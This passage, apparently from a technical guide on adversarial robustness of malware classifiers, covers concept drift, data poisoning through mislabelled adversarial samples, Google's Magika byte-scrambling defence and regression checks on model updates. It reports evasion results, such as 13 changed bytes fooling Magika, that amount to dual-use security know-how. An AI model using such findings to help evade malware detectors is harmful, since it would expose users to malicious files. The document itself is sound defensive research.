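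Smoothing therefore cannot replace adversarial training against attackers who add large amounts of content. It is more useful when the attacker can change only a few bytes or instructions. It is also more useful as a second check on files that a faster classifier cannot classify confidently, because classifying every file 1,000 times would be too slow for most scanners.

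## Keeping the classifier robust after release

A classifier that passes every test before release can become easier to evade afterwards, even if nobody alters it. Attackers may learn to modify their samples in ways its training did not cover. The files, traffic or messages it receives also change over time, which researchers call *concept drift*. Krisiloff (2019), of the security company FireEye, wrote in *Churning Out Machine Learning Models* that building a model is only the beginning because the threats keep changing.

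### When attackers gain new changes

McFadden and colleagues measured the effect of new changes by withholding half of the gadgets when they hardened seven detectors. They then attacked the detectors six times. The first attack used only the gadgets from the hardening, and each later attack added another tenth of the full set.

REPLICANT's success rate rose from 8.7% to 91.3% against the detectors hardened on its own samples, and from 49.5% to 96.1% against those hardened on APG's. The gap due to the choice of generator therefore shrank from about 41 percentage points to about 5.

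These detectors could have learned to resist the withheld gadgets, since REPLICANT's success rate was 9.9% when hardening covered the full set of gadgets. The test was also fairly mild, because the new gadgets were the same kind of change as the old ones. Real attackers can collect more gadgets by taking code from more harmless apps, and those with the source code can rewrite the malware itself.

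A robustness figure therefore means little without the set of perturbations used in the test. Detectors that had looked robust became almost defenceless when the attacker's list of perturbations doubled, even though the detectors' weights had not changed. McFadden and colleagues say their attack success rates depend on the gadgets and the dataset, and are not an upper limit on what attackers can do.

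Larger changes of a kind used in training can also evade a hardened classifier. Li and colleagues trained their Windows malware detector on small PGD changes, then attacked it with changes four times as large. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the attack succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 9% when training had used the larger changes. But training on the larger changes lowered the detection rate for unaltered malware by 10 to 16 percentage points, compared with at most 8 for the smaller ones.

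### When ordinary inputs shift

Malware changes partly because its developers test it against detectors. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that developers often submit early versions to public scanning services. In the data Li and colleagues used, 27% to 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared the month before.

Without updates, detectors quickly start to miss more malware. McFadden and colleagues found that detectors trained on half of the apps from 2021 missed 35.6% of the malware in the other half. They missed 63.8% of malware from 2022, 86.6% from 2023 and 95.0% from 2024, although nobody had altered these apps for the test. Some of the misses may reflect doubtful labels, because an app counted as malware if as few as two antivirus scanners flagged it. When the researchers required four scanners, the miss rate still rose steeply, from 15.6% for 2021 to 66.2% for 2023.

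The usual remedy is *active learning*, in which experts regularly label a selection of new samples and the defender retrains the classifier with them. McFadden and colleagues simulated this by adding the 400 apps each month that the detector was least sure about, about one in twelve of those in their dataset. They also tried running one REPLICANT hardening round on each month's malware and adding the resulting adversarial samples to the update.

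The table compares five ways of maintaining the detectors up to the end of 2024, three years after the earliest training period. "F1 over time" is roughly the average of the monthly F1 scores on unaltered apps. The other columns show the average success rates of two REPLICANT attackers.

| Maintenance | F1 over time | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9 | 93.9 |
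| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2 | 88.5 |
| Hardening before release | 29.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Hardening, then monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Monthly updates with new adversarial samples | 49.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Monthly updates restored much of the lost detection but weakened the hardened detectors, raising the white-box attacker's success rate from 0.1% to 19.4%. A likely reason is that the new data included no adversarial samples, so the detectors could rely again on features that attackers can add. Adding new adversarial samples to each update kept nearly all the detection and robustness, but it requires a hardening round every month. Even the best F1 score in the table is low, since the unhardened detectors averaged 80.4 in their first month.

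McFadden and colleagues trained the attackers' policies at the start of this test and used them unchanged against every later version of the detectors. The 0.6% therefore shows that the updates preserved resistance to an old attacker. A retrained attacker might do much better. In McFadden and colleagues' earlier test, an attacker trained against the hardened detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% in the table, though the two tests covered different periods. MalGAN also did much better each time Hu and Tan retrained it.

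### Mislabelled samples in the training data

Regular updates add outside files to the training data, and some of them will be adversarial samples from real attackers. These samples help harden the classifier if they are labelled correctly, but any that an automatic system has labelled benign will train the classifier to let similar files through.

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* describes a test of both cases. A hypothetical defender labels new samples with a separate classifier, and any adversarial sample that also fools this classifier enters the training data as benign. The researchers varied the share of wrong labels from 0 to 100% and the share of adversarial samples in the training data from 0.1% to 20%, and trained 99 classifiers on each of two datasets.

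On the dataset sorted by malware family, 26.1% of adversarial samples evaded the original classifier. When mislabelled adversarial samples made up 0.5% of the training data, the evasion rate rose to 92.8%. The F1 score on ordinary files stayed at 0.996, so a defender who tested only on those files would have missed the increase.

Correctly labelled samples lowered the evasion rate. On the family dataset, training still generally helped when 10% of the added samples had the wrong label, but it did harm at 20% or more. On the other dataset, which is sorted by malware type, it helped with up to 20% wrong labels and sometimes with 30%.

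The jump to 92.8% may be unusually large because the classifier for the family dataset had overfitted and caught only 27.5% of the malware in the other dataset. The test samples came from the same generators as the mislabelled ones, so the result applies best to attackers who use those generators. But the type dataset showed the same pattern, and real attackers reuse tools.

These results suggest several checks:

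- **Use evidence that the attack does not affect.** The deployed classifier is the worst possible labeller, because it calls every sample that evades it benign. Running the file and observing its behaviour is safer, as is asking an analyst.
- **Estimate the share of wrong labels.** If an analyst finds 5 errors among 100 randomly chosen adversarial samples, the true share could still be about 11%, which is already close to the level that did harm on the family dataset.
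- **Record and limit sources.** The defender should store where each file and label came from, so that it is possible to remove a bad source and retrain. A limit on how many files one source can contribute makes deliberate poisoning harder.
- **Check what generators return.** While building the dataset, the researchers found that one generator had returned the same file for different inputs 2,475 times and had returned the input unchanged 502 times. Comparing file fingerprints catches both faults.
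- **Test every update on adversarial samples with known labels.** These samples must stay out of the training data. A sudden fall in their detection rate can reveal poisoning that the ordinary F1 score hides.

### Magika, a production case

Google's Magika is a neural network that identifies file types. Gmail uses it, along with other checks, to decide which specialised malware scanner should examine an attachment. If Magika misidentifies a malicious file, Gmail may send it to a scanner that cannot detect the threat.

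Google had published Magika, and Gmail ran the same version, so attackers had white-box access to a production system. With Gmail's permission, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues measured how many bytes an attacker would have to change to evade it (*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, 2025). On seven common file types, changing 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time without breaking the file format. In one end-to-end test, a malicious PDF reached an account the researchers controlled, though they also had to get it past other file-type checks.

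Nasr and colleagues tried adversarial training as a defence, training a private model on clean files mixed with adversarial versions that had up to 5, 10 or 15 changed bytes. The model became more robust to changes within the training limit, but attacks that exceeded the limit succeeded nearly every time. Accuracy on untouched files fell from 99% to 97% with the 10-byte limit and to below 90% with the 15-byte limit. They pointed out that even a small loss of accuracy would affect millions of users, and they did not pursue the method further.

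This version of adversarial training was weaker than it could have been. The generator attacked the public model throughout, so it never searched for weaknesses in the private model as that model changed. Attacking the private model might have given more protection, though it could also have reduced accuracy further.

Google's deployed defence scrambles the input bytes with a secret key before the model reads them, rather than using adversarial training. It applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten. Additional rounds significantly lowered the model's accuracy. The private model is trained on the scrambled bytes. An attacker without the key can train substitute models, but changes that fool the substitutes rarely fool the private model. Even with 512 substitutes and 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling takes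 less than a microsecond per file.

The drop from 90% success with 13 changed bytes to 20% with 50 overstates the effect of scrambling, because the first attacker had the exact model and the second did not. Keeping the model private helps even without scrambling. When the researchers retrained Magika from a different random starting point, an attacker with one substitute model and 10 changed bytes succeeded 35% of the time. Attackers who trained more substitutes regained much of the lost success, and scrambling was the only defence tested that held up well against them.

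An attacker who obtains both the key and the model could still succeed, as could one who can send a very large number of test files. If the key leaked, Google would need to choose another and train a new model with it. The key was an easy way to make evasion harder for a file-type classifier whose published version had exposed it to white-box attacks. It would be less useful to a defender whose attackers can query the classifier freely.

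### What to monitor and when to start a new round

Correct labels often arrive late, so a defender needs signals that don't depend on them. *Transcend*, a framework from 2017, statistically compares the samples a classifier receives with those it was trained on. This can detect drift before the classifier starts making consistently poor decisions. But an adversarial sample may look like an ordinary benign file, so the defender also has to test the classifier with attacks.

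Both drift studies used monthly updates, which are a reasonable starting point for malware. Each update needs enough new labels. Li and colleagues used 500 a month because, with fewer, the threshold required for a low false-positive rate became so extreme that the detector was unusable. Some events should trigger action before the next scheduled update:

| Signal | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
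| More inputs look unlike the training data | Drift | Label a selection and bring the next update forward |
| Detection of newly labelled malware falls at a fixed false-positive rate | Drift | Update with new data and new adversarial samples |
| False alarms rise | Harmless inputs have changed | Add recent harmless inputs and reset the threshold |
| A newly trained generator succeeds more often | Hardening has weakened, or the generator has improved | Run more hardening rounds |
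| A real evasion uses a change that is not on the list | Attackers have gained a new kind of change | Add it to the perturbation set and harden again over several rounds |
| The model or a secret key leaks | Attackers have gained white-box access | Repeat the white-box tests and replace the key or model |

The defender should set the trigger levels in advance and allow for random variation. If an attack succeeds on 5% of 300 programs one month and 8% of another 300 the next, the difference could easily be due to chance. Repeating the attack on more programs takes less effort than an unnecessary hardening round.

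A defender can also prepare for unknown changes by repeating the test with withheld gadgets, hardening a trial version on part of the list and attacking it with the rest. The result roughly shows how much protection would remain if attackers found something new. If very little would remain, the defender should look for new kinds of change more often and rely less on this classifier alone.

### Checking an update for lost detections

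An update can improve the average detection rate and still miss malware that the previous version caught. Attackers can exploit this simply by sending old files again. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, measured such losses with the *negative flip rate*:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f_{\text{old}}(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } f_{\text{new}}(x_i) \ne y_i\}$$

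The negative flip rate is the number of samples that the old version labelled correctly and the new one labels wrongly, divided by the total number of samples $N$. Suppose the old version detects 900 of 1,000 malicious files. The new one detects 60 of the files that the old one missed, but misses 40 that the old one detected. The detection rate rises from 90% to 92%, but the negative flip rate is 4%.

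In tests on Android malware, classifiers updated mainly on new data typically had negative flip rates of about 3% for neural networks and up to 6.4% for linear classifiers. Retraining on all past data as well reduced the neural network's rate on one dataset from 3.2% to 1.2%, but this becomes impractical for large antivirus companies because about 450,000 new malware samples appear every day. Keeping a small store of old samples also lowered the rate, and a larger store nearly halved it.

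Ghiani and colleagues also added a penalty to the training loss for changing the old version's outputs:

$$\big(\alpha + \beta\,\mathbf{1}\{f_{\text{old}}(x) = y\}\big)\,\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f_{\text{new}}(x) - f_{\text{old}}(x)\rVert^2$$

With their settings, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the penalty has a weight of 1.5 for samples the old version labelled correctly and 1 for the rest. It cut the neural network's rate from 3.2% to 1.1% on one dataset and from 2.9% to 1.8% on another. On the second dataset, it also lowered the average share of malware detected from 84.9% to 81.3%. The penalty preserves some of the old version's mistakes as well as its correct answers. It therefore makes sense to leave new adversarial samples out of the penalty, because the update is meant to change their old scores.

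*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) reports that an updated image classifier can also lose resistance to attack on individual images, even when it becomes more robust on average. The defender should therefore count negative flips on adversarial samples as well as on unaltered ones.

A change in scores can cause problems even when the classifier ranks inputs better than before. Sift's *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?* describes this problem at a company that sells fraud scores. Its customers act on the highest scores, so if a new model gives higher scores overall, a customer with a fixed threshold may start blocking many more legitimate buyers.

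Before releasing an update, the defender can compare it with the current version as follows:

1. Reset both thresholds on the same recent benign inputs.
2. Run both versions on the same stored malware and list every lost detection. Losses concentrated in one active malware family matter more than the same number spread across inactive ones.
3. Repeat the comparison on the stored adversarial samples.
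4. Train a new generator against each version and attack only the malware that both versions detect. Otherwise the two success rates describe different files.
5. Run the new version alongside the current one on live inputs, without acting on its decisions, and compare the scores and the number of alarms.
6. Release it to a small share of users first, and keep the old version ready to restore.

If the update is urgent and loses only a few detections, antivirus signatures can catch those exact files until the next update. A slightly modified copy could still get through, so the next round of training should also include the missed files and adversarial versions of them.
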